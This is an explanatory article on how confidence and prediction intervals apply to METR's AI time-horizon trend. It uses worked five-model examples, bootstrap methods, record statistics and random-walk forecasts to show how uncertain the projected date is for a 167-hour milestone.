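# Confidence intervals on fitted AI trends and the uncertainty of milestone dates

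## Fitted trends and the dates read from them

Forecasters often estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability by fitting a line to the scores of models released over several years and extending it to the chosen level. The date where the line crosses is their estimate of the milestone date, the date on which an AI model first reaches that level. The estimate usually comes with an error bar, perhaps a year on either side. The bar is usually just a range for the crossing point, valid only if the trend keeps its shape, but many readers take it for the period in which the milestone will arrive.

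The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given success rate (50% here unless stated), where length is the time the task takes skilled humans. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has a time horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3, released in April 2025, has one of 110 minutes.

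### From scores to a date

Those two numbers differ by a factor of more than 3,000, and on an ordinary axis nearly all the early models would lie flat along the bottom. On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal multiples, so a quantity that doubles at regular intervals climbs in a straight line. Kwa and colleagues plotted about a dozen frontier models (the most capable of their day) by release date and fitted such a line by ordinary least squares, the standard method of making the squared vertical gaps between points and line as small as possible:

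log(time horizon) = α + β × release date

With the horizon on a base-2 logarithmic scale and the date in days, the slope β is the number of doublings per day. The horizon's doubling time is therefore 1/β, which came out at 207 days, or about seven months.

Getting from there to a date takes one more line of arithmetic:

milestone date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ starting level)

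The paper works through an example with o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024 with a time horizon of 39 minutes. The threshold is one working month, or 167 hours, which is 257 times as long and almost exactly eight doublings away. At 218 days per doubling, a slightly slower pace than in the main fit, eight doublings would take 4.8 years, giving a date of September 2029. The full method starts from the fitted line instead of a single model, and its central estimate is mid-2029.

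The formula also shows which errors move the date most. If o1's true horizon were only half as long, the date would slip by one doubling, about 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would slip by 4.8 years. In March 2026 METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake in its own analysis had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If the fix had lowered every model's horizon by that much, the date would have slipped by a little over two months. But it lowered earlier models' horizons less, so it also flattened the slope slightly, and the effect of a slope error on the date grows with every doubling still to come. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) said that the long-run slope and the 167-hour date mattered most, ahead of any one model's score.

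### How METR measures a time horizon

The original suite held 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take a person only seconds: picking out which of four files is a shell script takes three. One of the longer ones takes eight hours and consists of rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length. Each model then tried each task about eight times. For every model the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

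chance of success = σ(b × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the task's length, b sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracketed term is zero and the chance is 50%.

A model's 50% time horizon measures how hard a task it can manage, not how long it can work. Models that succeed at a task are usually much faster than people. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task near its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

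In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out that release dates are not used to estimate time horizons, only to chart them. The straight line on the chart is therefore a finding about the models rather than a product of the measure, and they do not dispute it. They also note a weakness in the measure. Experts supplied the lengths of 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged 2026 suite because usable human timings were missing.

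Kwa and colleagues wanted a threshold at which AI might produce large economic value or do catastrophic harm. They chose 167 hours, the number of working hours in a month, for two reasons. First, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued in 2023 that an AI able to outperform most experts given a month for a task would also surpass humans at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Second, new employees start to be useful after roughly a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge of a job as a new colleague does.

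### Four questions on one chart

A fitted trend line extended to a threshold can be used to estimate four different things: where the line will be on a given date, what the next model will score, when the line will cross the threshold, and when an actual model will first cross it. Some of these estimates are much less certain than others.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, extended the 2019–2025 trend and projected a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours for the end of 2026. As Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Claude Opus 4.6 then came out only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. At one doubling every seven months, a model starting from Opus 4.5's score would have gained about 28% in that time and reached 6.4 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. That estimate is very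 uncertain (its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it does not rule out 6.4), but it shows that the trend line alone gave little information about that particular model.

Rolling a die is a simpler example of the same gap. If you roll a fair die 10,000 times, the average will fall within 0.04 of 3.5 about 98% of the time. The next roll can still be anything from 1 to 6, and another million rolls would give a more precise estimate of the average without narrowing that range.

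Now suppose that the scores climb, so that a player's score in round n is n plus one roll of the die. The average score in round n is then n + 3.5, with no uncertainty, and the line through these averages reaches 20 halfway between rounds 16 and 17. The player can first score 20 or more as early as round 14, by rolling a six, and will do so by round 19 at the latest, when even a one is enough. The chance of doing so by round 16, before the line reaches 20, is 72%, because the player has three tries by then (with chances of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2) and needs only one to succeed.

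AI developers release several models a year, and only one has to land well above the trend line to pass a threshold early. The first model to pass it will therefore tend to do so before the line does. How much earlier depends on how widely models scatter around the line. METR fits its line to frontier models, which are the better ones, so its line already includes part of this effect.

Somebody also has to measure the model that crosses the threshold. METR does not test every release, and by May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours, about a tenth of the 167-hour threshold, were unreliable with its task suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new round of METR's results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),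 the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones.

### What can make the date wrong

The slope and height of a line fitted to about a dozen models are only approximate, and most published error bars describe this uncertainty about the fitted parameters. New models also land above or below the line, a spread known as residual scatter. The trend itself may also bend, speed up or stall, so that a line that fits the past well no longer describes the future, which is called structural uncertainty. In a possible example, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was improving them about twice as fast in October 2026 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

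All three concern the date on which a model scores 167 hours. Even a perfect forecast of the score would not show whether a model with that score can do what readers imagine.

### From a benchmark month to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues say in a footnote that they are forecasting a one-month horizon on software tasks, not the general one-month AI that Ngo described. A reader who sees "one-month AI" on a chart may well picture a system that can take over a month of an engineer's job. But the tasks are designed so that a program scores the result, nobody else is involved, the environment doesn't change, and few mistakes ruin an attempt.

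The people who set the task lengths were also new to each problem. The researchers took a handful of real issues from one of their own code repositories and compared how long outside contractors and the code's maintainers took to fix them. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long; one fix that took a maintainer 5 minutes took a contractor 81. If that ratio held for long projects, work that takes a newcomer 167 hours would take someone who knows the code between 9 and 33 hours. A handful of small issues is thin evidence for this conversion, but it is hard to doubt that people who know the code are faster.

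The date also depends on the success rate required. Horizons at an 80% success rate are 4 to 6 times shorter than at 50%, a gap of two to two and a half doublings, so on the same trend a model would reach 167 hours at 80% some 14 to 18 months later. METR notes that some work needs 98% or more, and the suite is too small to measure horizons much beyond that. The field of work makes an even bigger difference. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by sight, which would delay the date by three to nearly four years if horizons there doubled at the same pace.

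These calculations all assume that real work lags the benchmark by a constant factor. A constant lag is manageable for a forecaster because it adds a fixed number of doublings. Slower progress on real work would be a much bigger problem, because the gap would keep widening. In the original paper, the researchers scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a limited resource that the model can waste. Each extra point lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points. But on tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and cleaner halves. This is some evidence against a widening gap, but it doesn't cover the kind of work that sceptics worry about. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

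OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the success rate of the company's agents on its own research tasks at 46% in October 2026 for tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. The agents' 50% time horizon on that work was therefore around three hours or less, although a model from February had already scored about 12 hours on METR's suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the charts mislead on the pace as well as the level, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's line predict. His case on the level is strong, but his evidence on the pace is too limited to overturn or confirm a trend. It covers four months at one company, which had to estimate how long its tasks would take a person.

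Equal distances on the time scale may also represent unequal increases in difficulty for an AI. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time, they found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. They see no reason why tasks longer than the 30 hours their data covers should follow the old pattern, and a line drawn to 167 hours assumes that they will. The meaning of a horizon is also unsettled for very long tasks. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. At the time of that note, METR's suite had no tasks involving interaction with a human, so the question had no right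 answer.

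## How well the fitted line is known

Even if the trend in time horizons is a straight line on a logarithmic axis and stays one, its slope and height would still be uncertain. A confidence interval measures that uncertainty.

### What the 95% refers to

A 95% confidence interval is a range made by a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The true value, such as the slope of the line, is fixed but unknown, while the interval changes with the sample. The 95% describes the procedure over many samples, since any single interval either contains the true value or misses it.

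NIST's *Single-Use Calibration Intervals*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, gives an example using a thermocouple, a sensor that converts temperature into voltage. An engineer who knows the voltage reads the temperature off a fitted curve, much as a forecaster reads the date for a given horizon off a trend line. NIST generated 50 artificial data sets from a known curve plus random errors and calculated a 95% interval from each. The true temperature lay inside 47 of the 50 intervals. Over 10,000 data sets, the share was 93.5% rather than 95% because the method is approximate.

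NIST could count how many intervals contained the true temperature because it had chosen that temperature. Nobody can do this for AI progress, since there has been only one history of AI models. The repeated samples are hypothetical, and whoever calculates the interval has to decide what would vary between them. Textbook formulas keep the release dates fixed and vary each model's random deviation from the trend, while METR's method keeps the models fixed and varies the tasks. Both give a 95% interval for the slope, but the two intervals account for different sources of random variation.

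### The least-squares formulas

The textbook interval is the estimate plus or minus t standard errors. A standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate would miss the true value over repeated samples. The multiplier t is close to 2 for large data sets and larger for small ones. For a straight line, it depends on n − 2, where n is the number of models, because the fit estimates two quantities, the line's slope and height. With five models, t is 3.18.

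standard error of the slope = s ÷ √Sxx

standard error of the line at date x = s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here s is the residual scatter, the typical vertical gap between a model and the line, and x̄ is the average release date. Sxx is the sum of the squared differences between each model's release date and x̄. It is larger when the models were released over many years, which makes the slope better determined.

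The 1/n term under the root is the uncertainty about the line's height at the average date. The other term comes from uncertainty about the slope. It is zero at the average date and grows with distance from it, because an error in the slope shifts the line more at dates farther from the average. Course notes from Penn State give an example using a line fitted to skin cancer deaths and latitude in US states. The 95% interval for the line is 11 deaths per 10 million people wide at 40 degrees north, which is close to the average latitude, and 30 wide at 28 degrees.

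A forecaster wants an interval for a date, though, and these formulas give one for the height of the line. To convert, divide by the slope:

standard error of the crossing date ≈ standard error of the line at that date ÷ slope

If the fitted line is one doubling too high, it reaches the milestone one doubling time too early. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in the line. A prediction interval for a new model also has to allow for how far individual models scatter around the line.

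### An example with five models

In January 2026 METR published new estimates of models' horizons from its enlarged task suite. Five of those models are enough to illustrate the formulas. The horizons and intervals below are METR's, but the last column and the arithmetic that follows are not part of its analysis.

| Model | Released | Horizon (minutes) | METR's 95% interval | Fitted line on that date |
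|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 | 87 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 | 110 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 | 184 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 | 303 |

The least-squares line rises by 2.42 doublings a year, or one every 151 days. It passes through 70 minutes on the average release date, 10 January 2025. Squaring the five gaps between model and line, measured in doublings, then adding them up, dividing by n − 2 and taking the square root gives s = 0.35 doublings, so a typical model lies above or below the line by a factor of about 1.3. With dates in years, Sxx is 4.5.

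The standard error of the slope is then 0.35 ÷ √4.5, or 0.16 doublings a year. Multiplying by 3.18 gives 0.52, so the 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.90 to 2.94 doublings a year. The corresponding doubling times are 192 and 124 days.

The threshold of 167 hours is 7.15 doublings above 70 minutes. At 2.42 doublings a year the line needs 2.96 years to get there, which takes it to late December 2027. Its standard error on that date is

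0.35 × √(1/5 + 2.96²/4.5) = 0.51 doublings

Multiplying this by 3.18 gives 1.62 doublings either way, so the line could be anywhere from about 54 to 510 hours on the day it is supposed to reach 167. Dividing 1.62 by the slope gives 0.67 years, so the line crosses 167 hours in late December 2027, plus or minus eight months. This range is approximate. The exact range, from a formula for reading values off fitted lines in *investr* (Greenwell and Schubert Kabban, 2014), runs from about 7 months before the central date to 10 months after it. The later side is longer because increasing the slope moves the crossing earlier by less than an equal decrease moves it later.

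Nearly all of the eight months comes from uncertainty in the slope. If only the height of the line were uncertain, the range would shrink to two and a half months either way.

The slope depends heavily on GPT-4, which came out almost two years before the other four models and accounts for 74% of Sxx. The other four alone fit a line just as closely (s is 0.34), but they span only nine months, and the 95% interval for the doubling time widens to 66–687 days. A close fit over a short period is therefore very weak evidence about the slope.

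METR's own fit to models released since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days, with a 95% interval from 107 to 161 days. The five-model example gives 151 days. METR's fit uses more models, and one of them could explain much of the difference. METR puts an updated version of GPT-4 from November 2023 at 3.6 minutes, while the example's line is already near 10 minutes on that date. Adding that model to the example would reduce its doubling time to 137 days.

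According to Penn State's notes, these formulas are appropriate for values within the range of the data, provided that the relationship is linear and the errors are independent, roughly normal, and equally variable throughout. The crossing date in the example, December 2027, is two years after the newest model, so its interval is valid only if the line continues unchanged for those two years. Independence is also doubtful, because the models are all scored on the same test.

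### What METR redraws

METR's original estimate of the doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval with a bootstrap instead of the textbook formula. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data at random many times and refitting the line each time.

METR's bootstrap resamples its results at three levels. The tasks come in families of similar problems, such as making crosswords of various sizes. The program first draws families at random, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family in the same way, and draws from the model's eight or so attempts at each task. From these resampled results, it calculates new horizons and fits a new line, which gives a new doubling time. Over 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the doubling times lie between 166 and 240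 days.

The program draws task families first because a model that can construct one crossword can probably construct another. If it drew every task separately, it would treat the two as independent evidence and make the interval too narrow.

The choice of tasks seems to affect the measured horizons much more than chance variation between attempts does. When METR moved to new testing software, it reran five models on the original tasks. Their horizons changed by between 5% and 35%, partly because of the software. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 289 minutes to 270, a small change compared with its earlier 95% interval of 104 to 1,285 minutes. METR says that its intervals overstate how much results vary between runs. In a March 2026 analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR called the selection of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in the horizons, often amounting to a factor of two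 in either direction.

Adding tasks reduces this uncertainty. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. The upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval was 4.4 times its estimated horizon with the original suite and is 2.3 times with the enlarged one.

The bootstrap uses the same models, with the same release dates, in every round. It also keeps each task's assigned length, the S-shape of the success curve, and the exponential form of the trend. In separate checks, Kwa and colleagues redrew the models, multiplied the task lengths by random factors, and tried different ways of weighting tasks and smoothing the curves. They report that the fitted trend is not sensitive to the weighting or the smoothing.

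The task lengths are a bigger worry for recent models. METR had usable human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and the other lengths are estimates. In a March analysis, METR compared estimates with measured times where it had both, and concluded that about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, the tasks listed as longest are also likely to be ones whose lengths were overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the most capable models by around 30%, although METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

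Such a correction would hardly affect older models, which failed the long tasks anyway, so it would flatten the fitted line. In the five-model example, lowering only Opus 4.5's horizon by 30% would delay the crossing by two months. The choice of success curve raises a similar problem, since METR found that reasonable alternatives lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

### Errors that all models share

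The doubling time can be known to within about 20% even though each model's horizon is uncertain by a factor of two either way, because the models' errors are not independent. If a suite happens to contain many tasks that are easy for AI given their length, every model's horizon comes out too high. Kwa and colleagues found that these errors are highly correlated between models, so they are more confident in the slope than in any particular model's horizon.

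In symbols, with horizons in doublings:

measured horizon of model i = true horizon of model i + c + eᵢ

The shared error c is the same for every model, while eᵢ applies only to model i. Changing c moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. If METR's tasks made the horizons of all five models in the example look twice as long as they are, the corrected line would still rise by 2.42 doublings a year, but the date when it reaches 167 hours would be 151 days later. If only Opus 4.5's horizon were overstated by a factor of two, the corrected slope would fall to 2.23 doublings a year, and the doubling time would lengthen from 151 days to 164.

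The table contains a hint of this shared error. METR's intervals for the five models imply a standard error of about half a doubling for each. If those errors were independent, the models would typically scatter around the line by at least that much, but they scatter by only 0.35 of a doubling. Five points could easily fall this close to the line by chance, so this only weakly supports what Kwa and colleagues found with the full data.

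The textbook interval misses errors shared by all the models. It is calculated from s, the scatter around the line, and an error that moves every model equally moves the line with them and leaves s unchanged. The eight months in the example therefore don't allow for the possibility that the whole suite is too easy or too hard. METR's bootstrap can pick up such errors because it redraws the tasks, but it always keeps the same models, so it leaves out the luck in which models developers released and how good each turned out to be. Neither interval covers all the uncertainty about the line, even if the trend is a perfect exponential.

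Megan Kinniment of METR wrote that its researchers were most confident that there is some kind of exponential trend on their tasks, less sure of the exact doubling time, and least sure of the exact horizons. The comment was a reply to *Notes on the long tasks METR paper from a HCAST task*, a post by someone who had contributed a task to the suite.

### When new tasks tilt the line

Errors in the horizon estimates are only partly shared across models. GPT-4's estimate depends mostly on tasks that take people a few minutes, and Opus 4.5's on tasks that take hours. If the long tasks in a suite happen to be easy for AI, the estimates for recent models rise but those for older models don't, so the fitted line gets steeper.

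METR's new task suite lowered the estimate for the original GPT-4 by 35% and raised the estimates for GPT-5 by 55% and Opus 4.5 by 11%. Fitting the five-model line to the old estimates gives a doubling time of 180 days and a crossing in August 2028, while fitting it to the new ones gives 151 days and December 2027. Both fits use the same models and release dates, so the difference of more than seven months in the crossing date comes from measuring the models again, mostly with different tasks.

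The doubling time in METR's trend since 2023 changed in the same direction, from 165 days to 131, using mostly the same models. The new figure is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that the interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. But 155 of the 228 tasks in the new suite came from the old one, 53 of them with revisions. With so much overlap, the doubling time should have changed much less than it did.

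METR's explanation is that the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A bootstrap can't account for that because it only resamples the tasks already in the suite. Its interval therefore covers only the chance variation from drawing tasks of the same kind. If METR starts using a different kind of task, the estimated doubling time can change by more than the interval suggests, even if AI progress hasn't changed.

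## How far new models fall from the line

A prediction interval is a range for a single future observation, such as the next model's time horizon. Unlike a confidence interval, it covers the scatter of individual models as well as the uncertainty about the line. Its 95% also refers to repeated samples. If we fitted a new line and calculated a new interval for each sample, one more model would fall inside the interval 95% of the time.

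### One more term under the root

The gap between a new model's score and the fitted line has two parts:

new score − fitted line = (new score − true line) + (true line − fitted line)

The first bracket is the new model's own deviation, which has a variance of s², the square of the residual scatter. The second is the error in the fitted line, and its variance is the square of the standard error used for the confidence interval. The new model played no part in the fit, so the two are independent and their variances add:

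variance = s² + s² × (1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

standard error for a new model at date x = s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

The only change from the formula for the line is the 1 under the root. The t multiplier stays the same.

The extra 1 in the prediction interval formula can make the interval much wider. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* gives an example in which the average skin cancer death rate at 40 degrees north is known to be exactly 150 per 10 million, with a standard deviation of 20 between places. The rate in Columbus, Ohio, could still easily be anywhere from 110 to 190. With the real data, the prediction interval for a place at that latitude runs from 111 to 189, about seven times as wide as the confidence interval for the line.

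### Claude Opus 4.6 against the five-model line

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The line fitted to the five earlier models is at 7.1 hours on that date. The line's standard error there is 0.23 doublings, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.2 to 11.9 hours. For a new model, the standard error is 0.42 doublings, and the prediction interval runs from 2.8 to 17.8 hours.

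METR measured Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, just outside the confidence interval and well inside the prediction interval. With so few models in the fit, a new one would land at least this far from the line, above or below, about one time in six even if the trend had not changed. Someone who mistook the confidence interval for the range of likely scores might still have concluded that progress had sped up.

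It is not surprising for a model to fall outside the confidence interval. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the five models that determine the line, has a horizon of 60 minutes, while the line's confidence interval on that model's release date runs from 61 to 123 minutes.

METR published the five horizons before its March 2026 correction and this figure for Opus 4.6 after it, so they are not strictly comparable. If the correction lowered the Opus 4.6 figure by the maximum of 20%, the uncorrected figure would have been 15 hours, still inside the prediction interval. Correcting the five older horizons instead would lower the line a little at Opus 4.6's date and leave the model somewhat further above it.

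### What more data would change

Suppose the example had ten or a hundred times as many models, spread over the same dates and scattered just as widely around the same line. The intervals for 5 February 2026 would be as follows.

| Models in the fit | 95% confidence interval for the line (hours) | 95% prediction interval for a new model (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 to 11.9 | 2.8 to 17.8 |
| 50 | 6.4 to 7.8 | 4.3 to 11.6 |
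| 500 | 6.8 to 7.3 | 4.4 to 11.4 |
| Unlimited | 7.1 | 4.4 to 11.3 |

As more models are added to the fit, the confidence interval shrinks towards a single value. The prediction interval also narrows at first, mainly because the t multiplier, which allows for a poor estimate of the scatter, falls from 3.18 with five models to 2.01 with 50. After that, extra data makes almost no difference to the prediction interval, because individual models still scatter around the line however well the line is known. With 500 models in the fit, most of them would lie outside the confidence interval.

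### The same comparison for a distant date

The two intervals differ much less for the date on which the line reaches 167 hours. In late December 2027, the standard error for a new model is

0.35 × √(1 + 1/5 + 2.96²/4.5) = 0.62 doublings

Multiplying by 3.18 gives 1.96 doublings, and dividing by the slope of 2.42 doublings a year gives 0.81 years. The range for the date is therefore about ten months either way, compared with eight months for the line alone. Within this range, 167 hours would be an unsurprising score for a newly released model.

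New models scatter around the line by the same amount on every date, while the uncertainty about the line itself varies with the date. The scatter alone would give a range of 5.5 months either way. Combining it with the 8.0 months from uncertainty about the line gives 9.7 months rather than their sum of 13.5, because it is the variances that add.

The trend is also steep compared with the scatter. A typical deviation of 0.35 doublings equals only 53 days of progress when horizons double every 151 days. If horizons doubled every two years, it would equal more than eight months.

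So confusing the confidence interval with the prediction interval is a serious mistake when forecasting the next model's score, where the prediction interval is 1.8 times as wide in doublings, but a minor one when forecasting a date two years away on a steep, tight trend. The mistake is minor in the second case partly because the example has so few data points. With 50 models, the uncertainty in when the line crosses 167 hours would be 1.6 months either way, while the range for a new model would still be 3.8 months either way.

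### What the scatter consists of

The formula uses s as the spread of models around the trend, but s is calculated from measured horizons, so it includes measurement error as well as real differences between models. A forecast of the next published score should include both, while a forecast of what the next model can do should include only the real differences. Five points are too few to separate the two.

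When METR recalculated horizons using only its private tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is almost exactly on the five-model line. The difference came almost entirely from a few public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the model may just be very good at optimisation problems. If so, its advantage is real, but how far that advantage lifts it above the line depends on how many such problems the suite contains.

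Fitting the success curve also adds error. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR counted all of those attempts as successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its scores were now higher. Without the failures on short tasks, the fitted S-curve drops more steeply and reaches 50% success at a shorter task length.

These measurement problems are worst for the newest models, whose horizons are close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's own horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings, compared with about half a doubling for each of the five earlier models. The prediction formula assumes the same scatter for every model. If a new model's scatter were twice that of the old ones, the prediction interval for February 2026 would run from 1.4 to 36 hours.

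The scatter may also be uneven at short horizons. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that going from a horizon of 4 minutes to one of 15 may be quite a small improvement, because task difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Models of nearly equal ability could therefore have very different horizons in that range. An estimate of s based on models with horizons of a few minutes may be too large for models with horizons of several hours.

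The shape of the scatter also affects how reliable a prediction interval is. UT Austin's *Using Statistics* explains that in large samples the estimated line is fairly reliable even if the errors don't follow a normal distribution, because it combines many of them. A prediction for one model doesn't benefit from this averaging. Penn State warns that the prediction interval depends strongly on the errors being normal, and five residuals are too few to check whether they are.

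In practice, prediction intervals are usually too narrow. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) explains that forecasts of new data are often less accurate than the fit to the old data suggests.

### The first model to cross

The first model to cross the threshold sets a record, and statisticians have studied records on a rising trend. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, analysed the case where the nth value is

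Xₙ = Yₙ + c × n

Here c is a constant rise per step and the Yₙ are independent random deviations with the same distribution. Researchers first used this model for sports records in improving populations, and later for record temperatures in a warming climate.

Without a trend, each of the first n values is equally likely to be the highest, so the nth value is a record with probability 1/n, and records become rarer over time. With a rising trend, the chance of a record usually settles at a constant level. For deviations that follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail, that level is 1 − e⁻ᶜ, where c is the trend's rise from one value to the next, measured in units of the distribution's scale.

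With the slope and scatter of the five-model example, this formula gives any given model a 52% chance of setting a record if there are 12 releases a year, and a 31% chance if there are 24. Doubling the releases therefore raises the number of records only from about six a year to about seven.

The effect on the milestone date is also modest. The table below shows how far, on average, the first model to reach 167 hours would be from the date the line crosses that level, if the line were known exactly, releases were evenly spaced, and deviations were independent and normal.

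| Releases a year | Scatter of 0.35 doublings | Scatter of 0.70 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 weeks later | 2 weeks earlier |
| 12 | 1 week earlier | 2 months earlier |
| 24 | 1 month earlier | 3.4 months earlier |

When developers release only six models a year and those models fall close to the trend line, the first model to pass a threshold comes slightly later, on average, than the date the line crosses it, because the line may reach the threshold weeks before anyone releases a model that could pass it.

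A release here means a model that could plausibly take the lead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale of ability, found several developers close together at the frontier. The higher release counts are therefore more plausible than if one company were far ahead.

A forecaster also has to know which models the line was fitted to. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extrapolates only from models that were the best available when they came out, and finds a rise of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A line through these models already runs above the typical new model, so moving the crossing date earlier to allow for a lucky release would count the same luck twice. For the same reason, the full corrections in the table would be too large for METR's frontier line.

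### When a jump lasts

So far, each model's deviation from the line has been independent of the one before, so a model landing far above the line doesn't help predict where its successor will land. Opus 4.6 was 0.76 doublings above the line, or 115 days ahead of the trend, and the next model might well have scored lower.

Developers build on their earlier models and copy each other's methods, so a jump above the line may last. The gain from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did not disappear with the next release. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, all the models that pushed the frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models.

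If every deviation lasts, the series is a random walk with drift. Each year's value is the previous value plus a constant drift μ and a random shock:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the quantity, and K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, work out how far a forecast from this model is likely to miss. The forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years from the latest value. The error is

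error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of τ future shocks

The estimated drift is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. Multiplying the drift error by τ multiplies its variance by τ², to give K²τ²/m. The future shocks are independent of each other and of the past, so their variances add up to K²τ. Altogether:

variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ²/m term corresponds to the slope uncertainty in a fitted line and shrinks as data accumulate, but the τ term does not. In the trend-line model, a new observation adds the same s² to the variance however far ahead it is, whereas here the part of the error that more data can't reduce grows with the length of the forecast. With five years of data, the variance is 1.2K² at one year ahead and 30K² at ten years, so the typical error is five times as large at ten years.

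Because K is also an estimate, errors measured in units of the estimated K follow a t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom instead of a normal one. This makes the average squared error, in units of the estimated K², larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five years of data.

A surprising result also shifts the two models' forecasts by different amounts. Adding Opus 4.6 to the five-model line moves the 167-hour date from late December 2027 to mid-October. The shift is limited because the new point is only one of six in the fit. A random walk starts from the latest value, so the whole jump carries forward, and its central date moves more than twice as far, from mid-December 2027 to mid-July.

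### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the random-walk model by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with the costs that followed, a method called hindcasting. They collected cost or price histories for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. From each past year, they forecast every later year for which they had data, using only the previous five yearly changes. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which they used the 6,391 that were for 20 years ahead or less.

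The errors grew with distance roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Shocks seemed to carry over from one year to the next, so Farmer and Lafond let each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. Setting θ to 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly all distances up to 20 years. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because they chose θ to fit those errors, and direct estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25. It still gives the model some support, since a single value of θ could easily have failed to fit so many distances.

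They also found that using more years of data reduced the errors, up to 16 years, the most they tried in the main comparison. If the pace of improvement had often changed permanently, old data would have been misleading and short histories would have worked better. Progress was slightly slower than the longest-range forecasts predicted, though for forecasts up to 11 years ahead the difference could have been due to chance.

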